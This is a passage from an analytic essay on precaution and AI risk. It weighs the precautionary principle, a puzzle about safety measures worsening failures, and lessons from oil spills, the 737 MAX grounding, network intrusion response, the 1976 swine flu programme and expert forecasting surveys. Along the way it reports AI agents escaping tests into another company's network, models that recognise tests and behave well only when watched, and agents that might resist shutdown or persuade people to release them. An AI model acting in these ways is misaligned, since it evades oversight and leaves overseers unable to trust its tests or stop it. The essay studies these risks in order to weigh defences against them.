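A rule on reporting incidents helps with both problems, because the reports are evidence. It also strengthens the case for delaying stronger measures, such as a ban, because waiting makes more sense the sooner people expect to learn the truth. A sceptic who wants to avoid a hasty ban therefore has a good reason to support early reporting.

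### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a principle for acting on incomplete evidence, but its versions differ a great deal. The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature holds that an activity should not proceed until people fully understand its potential harms. The 1992 Rio Declaration is much milder. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens, but it leaves open which measures are cost-effective.

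The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more careful version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It is the maximin rule that Tokson recommends for AI, but it applies only under conditions that come mostly from the political philosopher John Rawls. The people choosing must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined threats.

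These conditions fit some AI measures better than others. A company that stops a test run for a week gives up very little, so it easily meets the condition about gains. A permanent ban fails that condition for people who expect superintelligence to cure diseases, because they care a great deal about what they would lose. Many sceptics would also deny that extinction is a realistic outcome. Maximin still ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

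Some philosophers doubt that precaution rests on a single rule like Gardiner's. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) describes several precautionary practices in navigation that together match people's intuitions better than his principle does. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) keeps the principle but bases it on aversion to risk rather than to unknown probabilities. This approach also allows versions that give bad outcomes extra weight without considering only the worst one. That seems to fit AI better, because a person can be cautious about a 5% risk without claiming that the 5% is meaningless.

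Yoshua Bengio uses the precautionary principle more loosely. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* starts from the premise that nobody knows how to get a superhuman AI to behave as its developers intend. Given the stakes, Bengio argues, anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, and he finds that most such arguments fall far short. He writes that decision theory "leads to the precautionary principle", but in practice he weighs gains against losses. He would accept curing cancer a bit later if the delay made it less likely that everyone dies. This is closer to calculating expected losses than to maximin, and it depends on the estimates that people dispute.

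In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* went further. It demanded that developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy, and that governments license frontier AI as they do medicines and aircraft. In July, Xinhua had quoted Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grow. If "show" means anything close to "guarantee", the rule would halt the most advanced training until someone finds a way to guarantee safety. If "show" means passing the best available tests, the rule would be much less restrictive. Whether sceptics could accept the rule depends largely on which meaning a regulator chose.

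The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he argues that they forbid every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. Keeping a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. Rejecting nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives them an answer because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. A pause in AI development might prevent an accident, but it might also delay a medical treatment or give the lead to a less careful developer.

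Sunstein's objection works against the 1982 version of the precautionary principle but not against the Rio version, which forbids nothing. Gardiner can reply that the principle counts only realistic and unacceptable outcomes, and that a six-month product delay does not qualify. This reply is less convincing when the measure is a long pause and its opponents fear losing a war to whoever continues development. Then both pausing and continuing have an outcome that somebody finds unacceptable, so people have to compare the probabilities.

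Another reply is to count only the dangers of acting and of not acting for which there is some evidence. Invented disasters on the two sides roughly cancel out, as with Hiller and Hasan's mugger, but the number of real dangers is rarely the same on both sides. Sunstein still supports a narrower precautionary principle, which applies to catastrophes and takes the cost of the measures into account. An inexpensive measure that people can drop raises few of these worries, since a mistaken one does harm only while it is in force.

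### Safety that lets systems grow stronger

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that a safety measure can make a catastrophe worse because it works. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

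They apply the same reasoning to AI with four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. A failure here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful by its first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

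The argument's conclusion is that we should not provide AI safety. The three philosophers call it highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle, but they find the argument surprisingly hard to refute.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards. If they would otherwise have held the models back, the safeguards helped them proceed despite the risk.

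Safeguards can lead to more deaths if they delay an AI failure and make it worse. Suppose that without better safeguards, AI would fail now and kill 10,000 people. With them, it would fail later and kill a million with probability q, and otherwise never fail. The safeguards are then worth having only if q is below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues think safeguards are unlikely to be that reliable, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, while a powerful system can do great damage at random. And if AI's power to protect only just keeps pace with its power to harm, a temporary imbalance could cause a disaster.

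But this calculation assumes that the small failure would stop AI development, as a broken ankle stops a climb. AI companies would still have their chips, methods and customers after an accident, and could resume from roughly the point they had reached. The world might then suffer both the small failure and the large one. If the 10,000 deaths led to reforms with a 30% chance of preventing the later million, going without safeguards would have an expected toll of 710,000 deaths, and the safeguards would be worth having if they brought q below 71%.

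A lot depends on how much people would change after an early disaster. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection, using the example of a bomber who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Someone can save only the village. Letting it burn would make the first successful attack smaller, but it would obviously be wrong. They accept this, and agree that the effect of safety measures is complicated if a catastrophe is coming anyway. They reply that an early disaster might prompt better protection, and that AI that seems safe might attract more funding and bring the catastrophe forward. The paper gives no evidence for these claims about how companies and governments behave.

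The argument is also a weaker objection to containment than it first seems. Cappelen and colleagues have "no quarrel with ordinary mitigation efforts" unless these speed up the development of more powerful systems, but they warn that mitigation can make the timing of failures more variable. If damage grows with the square of the time before a failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. Equal chances of failure in year 5 and year 15 give an average of 125 units, although the average date is the same.

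They accept that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, because handles make a fall less likely and also let the climber slow a fall. A method for shutting down AI systems is like the handles if it will still work on much stronger systems. It is more like the chalk if it works only on today's systems and companies build stronger ones because they trust it.

What a company does after containing an incident also matters. An agent that escapes a test and loses its internet access has killed nobody, so it is an early sign rather than a failure in the paper's sense. Publishing what happened lets others learn from it without a disaster, whereas quietly fixing the hole deprives them of the warning. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the argument's consequences might include bans on certain research and restrictions on hardware, which would limit the harm a failure could do. The argument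 therefore does not favour leaving AI alone.

### False reassurance

People sometimes take more risks because a measure makes them feel safe. Suppose a monitoring system stops half of the accidents that begin, but managers who trust it cut other safety work until accidents are twice as likely to begin. The risk of an accident is then the same as before, even though they have paid for the monitoring.

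Safety tests can have this effect when a dangerous model can pass them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that safe models always pass. If a dangerous model passes half the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 5.3%. If it usually recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, the probability falls only to about 9.5%. In the ten-period example both figures are above 5%, so a protection that can be dropped later should stay in place, but a company that took the pass as proof of safety would remove it.

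*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), a report on a September meeting at UN headquarters, describes Bengio's view that cybersecurity and human monitoring are necessary but cannot be the only safeguards. If AI keeps gaining abilities and nobody solves alignment, he considers it almost certain that some systems will get through the defences. They might not need to break the software, since they could persuade a person to let them out.

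The usual approach is to use several safeguards at once, which works best when they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss one in ten dangerous actions will together miss one in a thousand. If a system can get past all three in the same way, such as by behaving well whenever it detects an observer, they will still miss one in ten. A company that assumed the checks were independent and multiplied their miss rates would then underestimate its risk of missing a dangerous action by a factor of a hundred.

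Testing is still useful despite these problems. A developer can publish each result with an estimate of how often the test misses dangerous models, and keep other protections in place until it has better evidence. But nobody has a very good estimate of that miss rate for models that recognise when they are being tested.

### Temporary rules that become permanent

The 5% threshold is based on the assumption that people would drop the measure if they learned that the danger was mild, but they might not. Officials who lift a rule risk being blamed for the next accident, while hardly anyone blames them for keeping it. Firms that have already paid to comply may want the rule to stay so that new competitors have to pay too.

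If there is a 50% chance that people will be unable to drop the measure, the threshold rises from 5% to about 22%. A 10% chance raises it to about 9%. A sceptic who says the measure will never be repealed is therefore arguing for a higher threshold, and can do so without disputing the risk estimate.

The American terrorism-insurance guarantee that RAND analysed began in 2002 as a temporary programme due to end in 2005, but Congress had renewed it four times by the end of 2019. The renewals may well have been sensible, since RAND found that the guarantee probably saved taxpayers money. But anyone who supported it in 2002 only because it would last three years got a longer programme than they had agreed to.

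At least one restriction on AI ended quickly. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI at first limited its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess what it could do. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. This limit was much easier to end than a law or a new agency would be, since it began as a request and the company had strong commercial reasons to end it.

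Lawmakers can write an expiry date into a rule, so that keeping it requires a new vote. This makes the rule easier to drop but may weaken it while it lasts. Pindyck notes that firms that expect a policy to end will probably put off some of the investments it is meant to encourage. An AI company might likewise delay building secure test facilities if it thought the requirement would lapse in a year. Expiry dates therefore work better for measures that take effect immediately, such as limiting an agent's internet access, than for measures that depend on years of construction.

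## The comparison with a leak, tested on cases from other fields

Containment-first makes sense for a household leak for several reasons:

1. Everyone can see the water.
2. There is a valve, and someone in the house may turn it.
3. Turning it costs little and does no harm.
4. The damage grows by the hour.
5. To repair the pipe, a plumber needs to know where it leaks but not whose fault it was.

The comparison supports early action on AI only where something similar is true of AI.

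### Which conditions AI meets

The first condition holds for confirmed incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened on another company's working systems. It does not hold for a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them, because the people watching it may see nothing wrong.

The second condition holds when a company runs a model on its own servers, since the company can stop it, but nobody can stop an open-weight model once other people have downloaded copies. Even when a model can be stopped, the people it puts at risk may not have agreed to that risk. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) compares the escapes of 2026 with industrial accidents in which fumes drift over a town whose residents never signed a contract with the plant. Hugging Face likewise had not agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's test. It could defend its own servers, but only OpenAI could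 end the test.

A valve also doesn't resist being turned, whereas an AI agent might resist being shut down. Mogull advises companies that use AI agents to isolate them as if they were hostile and to keep a kill switch that works without their cooperation.

The disruption and harm caused by stopping an AI system depend on what people use it for. Ending a test run delays the developer a little. Cutting off a model that hospitals and businesses rely on every day is more like closing a city's water main, which also leaves firefighters without water.

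The damage does grow by the hour while an agent is inside someone else's network, but the urgency of preventing a catastrophe that has not begun still depends on a forecast.

### Blame, cause and severity

The fifth condition is only half true of AI. Engineers can repair an AI system without deciding who was at fault, but "where it leaks" may be very hard to find. If the Hugging Face incident happened because people overlooked basic security, OpenAI could prevent a repeat by securing its test environment. If the training method gave the agents goals of their own, securing the environment would not remove that tendency from the model, and OpenAI would have to change how it trains its models.

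The comparison therefore gives a good reason to delay settling who is to blame, but not to delay looking for the cause. If a household closes the valve and never looks for the crack, the leak will return when the water comes back on. Something similar has already happened with AI, where one repair made in July 2026 did not last.

The comparison is also little help in judging severity. A dripping tap and a burst main both justify closing a valve, but only the burst main justifies sending a crew to dig up the road. In the same way, a sceptic can agree that a company should cut off a misbehaving agent without agreeing that governments should license frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). Licensing needs a separate argument, which will depend in large part on how severe the danger is.

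### Oil spills and toxic waste

American law on oil spills separates the clean-up from the question of who should pay. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The federal government has to ensure that removal starts immediately, and the Coast Guard or the Environmental Protection Agency directs the work. They can draw on a trust fund, including up to $50 million a year for emergencies without asking Congress each time. The government then recovers the money from the owner or operator of the ship or facility that spilled the oil.

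The Act makes this easier by basing liability mainly on ownership and control. With a few exceptions, such as an act of war, the owner or operator has to pay even if it took all reasonable care. Officials need to find out whose oil it is, which is usually much quicker than proving negligence. Gross negligence still matters later, because it removes the legal limit on what the company has to pay.

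The two questions can be settled years apart. The *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. Engineers capped the well that July, but a federal judge did not rule that BP had been grossly negligent until September 2014.

For about a month during the Deepwater Horizon spill, officials estimated that the well was releasing 5,000 barrels of oil a day, but scientists later put the flow at more than 50,000. In May, engineers tried to stop it by pumping heavy mud into the well. The attempt failed, probably in part because the oil was coming out too fast. Responders were right to start work before anyone had a good estimate of the flow, but they needed one to choose a method that would succeed.

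Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste, has found it harder to separate cleaning up from deciding who pays. Under a 1980 law, the EPA can clean a site with money from a public fund and sue the polluters afterwards, or it can make the polluters do the work. In 1989 the agency adopted a policy of "enforcement first", pursuing the polluters before spending from the fund. It had good reason to, since the fund could never have paid for every site, and companies that expect the public to pay have less incentive to be careful.

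But Superfund waste sites often have dozens of contributors, some of them long bankrupt, and courts could hold any one of them responsible for the whole bill. Companies sued each other and then their insurers. RAND found that in 1989 insurers spent 88% of their Superfund outlays on legal and other transaction costs. With an oil spill, it is usually obvious which company is responsible. An AI incident could resemble either case, depending on whether one company built and ran the agent or several companies supplied the model, the software around it and the faulty test environment.

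Congress dealt with some of the delay by letting clean-up work start before the disputes were settled. Since 1986, companies have generally been unable to challenge a clean-up plan in court until the EPA tries to enforce it. A company that obeys a clean-up order can later ask the fund for its money back if it was not liable. Both rules depend on the fund having money, but Congress let the taxes that supplied most of that money lapse for over 25 years.

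Under Superfund, the EPA also acts on early signs with limited measures but waits for an estimate of severity before committing to expensive ones. It can remove leaking drums quickly, normally within limits of one year and $2 million. It can spend the fund's money on a long-term clean-up of soil and groundwater only after studying the site and ranking its danger against that of other sites.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

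The 737 MAX is a useful test of containment-first because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced the same decision twice. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS kept pushing it down. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond, and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on the software.

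That December, FAA staff estimated that without a software fix there would be 15 more fatal accidents over the lifetime of the fleet, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft. The aircraft kept flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months after the crash. The estimate covered decades of flights by a fleet that was still growing, so the risk over the few months before the fix was due was much smaller. That may be how officials justified waiting.

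On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The next day, the FAA told regulators abroad in a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that it had no data yet "to draw any conclusions or take any actions". It also said it expected to require new software for the aircraft by April at the latest. Aviation authorities in dozens of countries grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA, as Axios reported in *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

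The FAA changed its mind on 13 March and grounded the aircraft, although investigators had not finished work on either crash. Wreckage and improved satellite data suggested similarities between the two flights, and the emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites "the possibility of a shared cause". The FAA acted because a common cause was plausible and the next flight might have the same fault.

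The order was also limited. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, and airlines could get permits to fly empty ones to storage or repair. The ban had no fixed end date, but the FAA could lift it by issuing another order. The agency then spent 20 months reviewing the flight control system. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* shows that the agency required four design changes, plus a sensor test and a check flight for each aircraft, before the aircraft could carry passengers again.

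As with the leak, containment came first and the search for the cause followed, but by January 2020 Boeing expected the grounding to cost it more than $18 billion. A measure that people can reverse with a single order may still be very expensive while it lasts.

The response to the first crash shows what can go wrong when officials assign blame too early. In February 2019, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off" caused by poor piloting. If poor piloting was the cause, reminding pilots what to do was a reasonable response. But the committee's investigators found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Bahrami defended the FAA's approach by saying that pilots are part of the system and the agency relies on them to do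 certain things.

Uncertainty about the cause was also a weak excuse for waiting. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, told the House Transportation Committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash, but he later wrote that it had known about the faulty sensor and what MCAS did in response. The final report on the crash took a year, but within weeks the FAA knew enough to see which part was dangerous. The committee's majority staff wrote their account after both crashes and were highly critical of the agency, so it is more reliable on who knew what than on what a reasonable official should have concluded in December 2018.

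This case applies to AI better than most. All 387 aircraft in the fleet had nearly the same design, so a fault in one was probably present in all of them, as it would be in copies of an AI model. But the FAA could compare two crashes and already had the legal power to stop every flight in the country. To stop an AI model, a government would need similarly clear evidence and similar legal power.

### Containing a computer intrusion

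When an AI agent breaks into another company's network, that is a computer intrusion, so the existing rules for intrusions apply fairly directly. The current American guidance, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). It defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding and notes that most incidents require some form of it.

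Under the guidance, company staff check that an incident has happened and make a rough estimate of its severity and urgency before they contain it. They need the estimate because they cannot deal with every incident immediately, and taking them in order of arrival would leave some of the worst ones waiting. So even in a field that practises containment-first, responders have to consider severity, though they can start with a quick guess and correct it later.

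Nelson and colleagues also suggest arranging containment measures, and permission to use them, in advance. A company can set its security software to isolate an infected machine automatically, or authorise its internet provider to block certain attacks without asking. It should also decide how long each measure is meant to last. An emergency fix might have to be removed within hours, and a temporary one within two weeks.

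They give two opposing warnings. One is that responders who act after checking only the machines they already know about may underestimate the intrusion and leave the attacker active elsewhere "indefinitely". An AI agent could cause the same problem if it had opened an account or left a program running on someone else's computer, because stopping the original run would then only appear to contain it.

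Nelson and colleagues also warn about delay. Companies sometimes leave an attacker connected, or redirect them to an isolated system, to watch what they do and collect evidence. Nelson and colleagues accept that this can be useful, and that a fuller investigation may conflict with a quick recovery. But the attacker could use the time to gain more access or reach other systems, and they tell responders to consult the legal department first.

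This trade-off usually favours stopping sooner when the intruder is an AI agent under test. A human attacker who loses access may disappear with the evidence, but a developer that ends a test still has the model and, if it kept proper records, a log of what the agent did. It can then rerun the task in a sealed environment. The rerun may not reproduce the behaviour, especially if the model detects a difference, but the developer still loses much less than it would by ejecting a human attacker it had hoped to watch.

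Containment is also only one stage of the work. Responders then look for root causes, delete malicious software, disable stolen accounts and fix every weakness the intruder used. If the attackers were a highly skilled group and the company can't tell how far they got, it may have to replace the hardware.

### How often alarms turn out to be false

Critics of precaution say that a habit of acting early leads governments to regulate many dangers that do not exist. The best-known attempt to count such mistakes is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency review. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and relevant websites, interviewed experts in industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 health and environmental cases that somebody had called false alarms.

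Only four of the 88 cases counted as genuine false alarms. A case counted if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence", which the researchers define as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies, then national ones, and used journal articles if neither was available.

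| Conclusion about the alleged false alarm | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The case was a trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| The alarm was false | 4 |

The four false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food to kill bacteria, extra planting of American maize in 1971 to make up for a plant disease that did much less damage than expected, and the 1976 vaccination against swine flu. The saccharin label shows how reasonable a false alarm can be. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and scientists took years to conclude that the mechanism doesn't operate in humans.

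Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Without the 24 cases they excluded for reasons other than the evidence, 64 remain. Of those, 4 (about 6%) were false alarms if all 32 undecided risks are real, and 36 (56%) were if none are. The count of false alarms is low partly because a case qualifies only once it has been proved harmless, which is very difficult to do.

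Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised how an earlier version of *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) classified risks as real. In Cox's view, the study did so when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Using criteria like these, researchers could classify even a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

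The definition also leaves out some of the harm that alarms do. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism appears among the unregulated alarms because no health agency restricted the vaccine, yet fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. An AI scare could do similar damage without any new law if, for instance, it led hospitals to give up a useful diagnostic tool.

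The study is good evidence against the narrower claim that the standard examples of overreaction are mostly proven mistakes. Critics themselves picked these examples, which include acid rain, asbestos in schools and damage to the ozone layer.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people. Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that some scientists also believed flu pandemics came about every 11 years. The last two had begun in 1957 and 1968, so another seemed almost due.

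David Sencer, then head of the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population, and President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to do it. The pandemic never came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of reports linking it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. They had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history of doubts about vaccines, puts the increase at about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

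The people who made the decision thought vaccination had almost no downside, and many of the experts who met Ford believed the vaccine was safe. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an officially requested study of what happened, describes one expert's summary of the reasoning, which was that vaccination was good for public health with or without a pandemic and the only avoidable harm was a pandemic without vaccination. On that view, vaccinating was better than waiting in either case, but this reasoning left out the possibility that the vaccine might hurt people.

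Including it would not have ruled out the programme, though. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccinating everyone would have prevented half the deaths and economic losses in a similar pandemic, the programme would have been worth its $135 million cost as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. Vaccinating 200 million people would also have caused about 2,000 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, at the death rate in the early reports, roughly 110 deaths. But it would have saved 16,500 lives in a pandemic, so even at a 1% chance of one, the expected number of lives saved would have exceeded those deaths. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of a pandemic could reasonably have preferred the programme to doing nothing.

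The bigger mistake was to compare it mainly with doing nothing. Manufacturers had about two weeks to order eggs for growing the vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. In *Reflections*, a chapter the National Academies have put online, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have separated the two decisions. Stored vaccine doesn't make anyone ill, and a stockpile would have let the government wait for an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before starting injections, which can't be reversed.

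A stockpile had risks too. In 1957 the pandemic arrived early, and people had received only about a quarter of the doses when large outbreaks began. Sencer and a few colleagues feared that many people would fall ill, and some might die, before the vaccine reached them. Edwin Kilbourne, who developed the vaccine strain and advised the government, still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months if the virus had returned. Whether waiting was better depends on who was right about the speed of delivery.

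The affair also shows a danger in shared measures. *Reflections* points out that an expert who expects a mild pandemic and one who considers a severe pandemic a remote possibility can both support vaccination without discussing how severe it would be. That made agreement easier in March. By July, two studies had suggested that the virus caused only mild illness, but Ford had no earlier estimate to revise. His advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. Neither statement had changed, so he had no reason to change course.

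One adviser had in effect asked what evidence would make the government change its plan, and what the new plan would be, but the committee never answered. People who agree on an AI measure but disagree about the danger could avoid this problem by writing down their separate estimates and the evidence that would lead each of them to drop or strengthen the measure. They wouldn't need to agree on a number, but they would need to have some of the argument that the measure was supposed to let them postpone.

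Public health officials lost credibility during the programme, and *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a modelling study, describes sustained effects on people's willingness to be vaccinated. A false alarm can therefore make the next warning less effective. If a government shut down a widely used AI model over a danger that proved imaginary, it would probably find a second shutdown much harder to justify, even with better evidence.

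### What cases picked with hindsight can show

Knowing the outcome makes each of these decisions look easier than it was. Grounding the 737 MAX seems obviously right because both crashes turned out to involve the same software, and the swine flu programme seems foolish because the virus disappeared. But acting on a warning can be a good decision even if the warning turns out to be a false alarm, and this can easily happen. If a measure is worth taking whenever the probability of harm is above 5%, people should take it when the probability is 10%, even though nine times out of ten there will be nothing to prevent.

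The choice of cases also distorts the record. The case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the 2001 volume that preceded the review of false alarms, are all of warnings that governments ignored for too long, such as those about asbestos, the first credible one of which came in 1898. A reader who saw only that volume would conclude that warnings are nearly always right, while someone who read only about swine flu might conclude the opposite. Few people write case studies of warnings that somebody checked and sensibly dropped, and a danger that an early measure prevented may look as if it never existed.

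Deciding how readily to act takes more than a complete count of false alarms and missed dangers. A National Academies text on environmental risk cites Page's argument that regulators need to know how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as how likely it is. An unnecessary label on saccharin and a vaccine that paralyses people each count as one false alarm, though the second is far worse.

Cases like these can still show that an arrangement is workable, as the oil-spill fund does, or reveal a kind of failure that planners had not considered. We can't use them to estimate how often early signs about AI will prove correct, because health and environmental hazards are not a fair sample of AI risks. They may also make containment look easier than it will be, because oil, toxic waste and viruses don't try to deceive the people containing them. Of these examples, only the computer intruder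 does, so the lessons from network security, including the warning about intrusions that responders have underestimated, probably deserve the most weight for AI systems that can recognise when people are watching.

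## What surveys of experts show about the disagreement

The sceptic at 0.1% and the worried expert at 25% in the worked example closely match two groups in a real project. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (people with exceptionally good records in forecasting contests), and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

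The institute asked the participants how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that humanity dies out or collapses and does not recover for at least a million years. The median answer was 0.1% among the sceptics and 25% among the worried participants. After eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

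Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether outside testers would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In the ten-period example, waiting was attractive because everyone learned the truth after one period. These participants expected seven years of evidence to settle about a twentieth of their disagreement, so the slow-learning rows of that table are probably more realistic.

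The main disagreements were about the longer term. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable AI, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

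The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The sceptics therefore thought AI could do serious harm, but mostly doubted that it would destroy humanity within this century. This doesn't help the case for acting quickly, because a government has little reason to hurry over a harm that may be 500 years away.

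One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy. By the threshold formula, this is true for any measure with a threshold below 1%, since both chances exceed it, but not for a measure with a threshold of 5%, which only the 25% chance would justify.

### Past accuracy and the sources of disagreement

If one group had a better record, governments could give its estimates more weight. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate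 on these, and that both had underestimated how fast AI would progress.

That result is a reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously, but it is weak evidence about who is right about 2100. The questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, and someone who is good at predicting the next three years may not be good at predicting the next 75.

*Why They Disagree* measures how much of the dispute is about the future. It used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one to find where each pair first diverged. About 40% of these points of divergence were causal claims, 26% were forecasts, and only 19% were claims about current facts, although such claims made up 39% of the guests' premises.

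This is encouraging for an argument that starts from an observed event, because people who disagree about extinction often accept the same facts. But podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the language models had to fill in many premises that the guests never stated.

### Closer agreement on smaller harms

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 members, who come from industry, universities and elsewhere. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel, superforecasters and members of the public about major risks from AI, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

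The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters made up most of the sceptical group in 2023, but on this smaller harm they were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. Experts and superforecasters both thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

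Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an event would cost $10 billion and a measure would cut its probability by a tenth. The measure would then be worth $620 million to the median expert, $700 million to the median superforecaster and $350 million to the median member of the public. The largest value is twice the smallest, whereas the two groups in 2023 differed by a factor of 250 over existential catastrophe. It is therefore much easier to agree on a measure against smaller harms.

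The panel's estimates for a far larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

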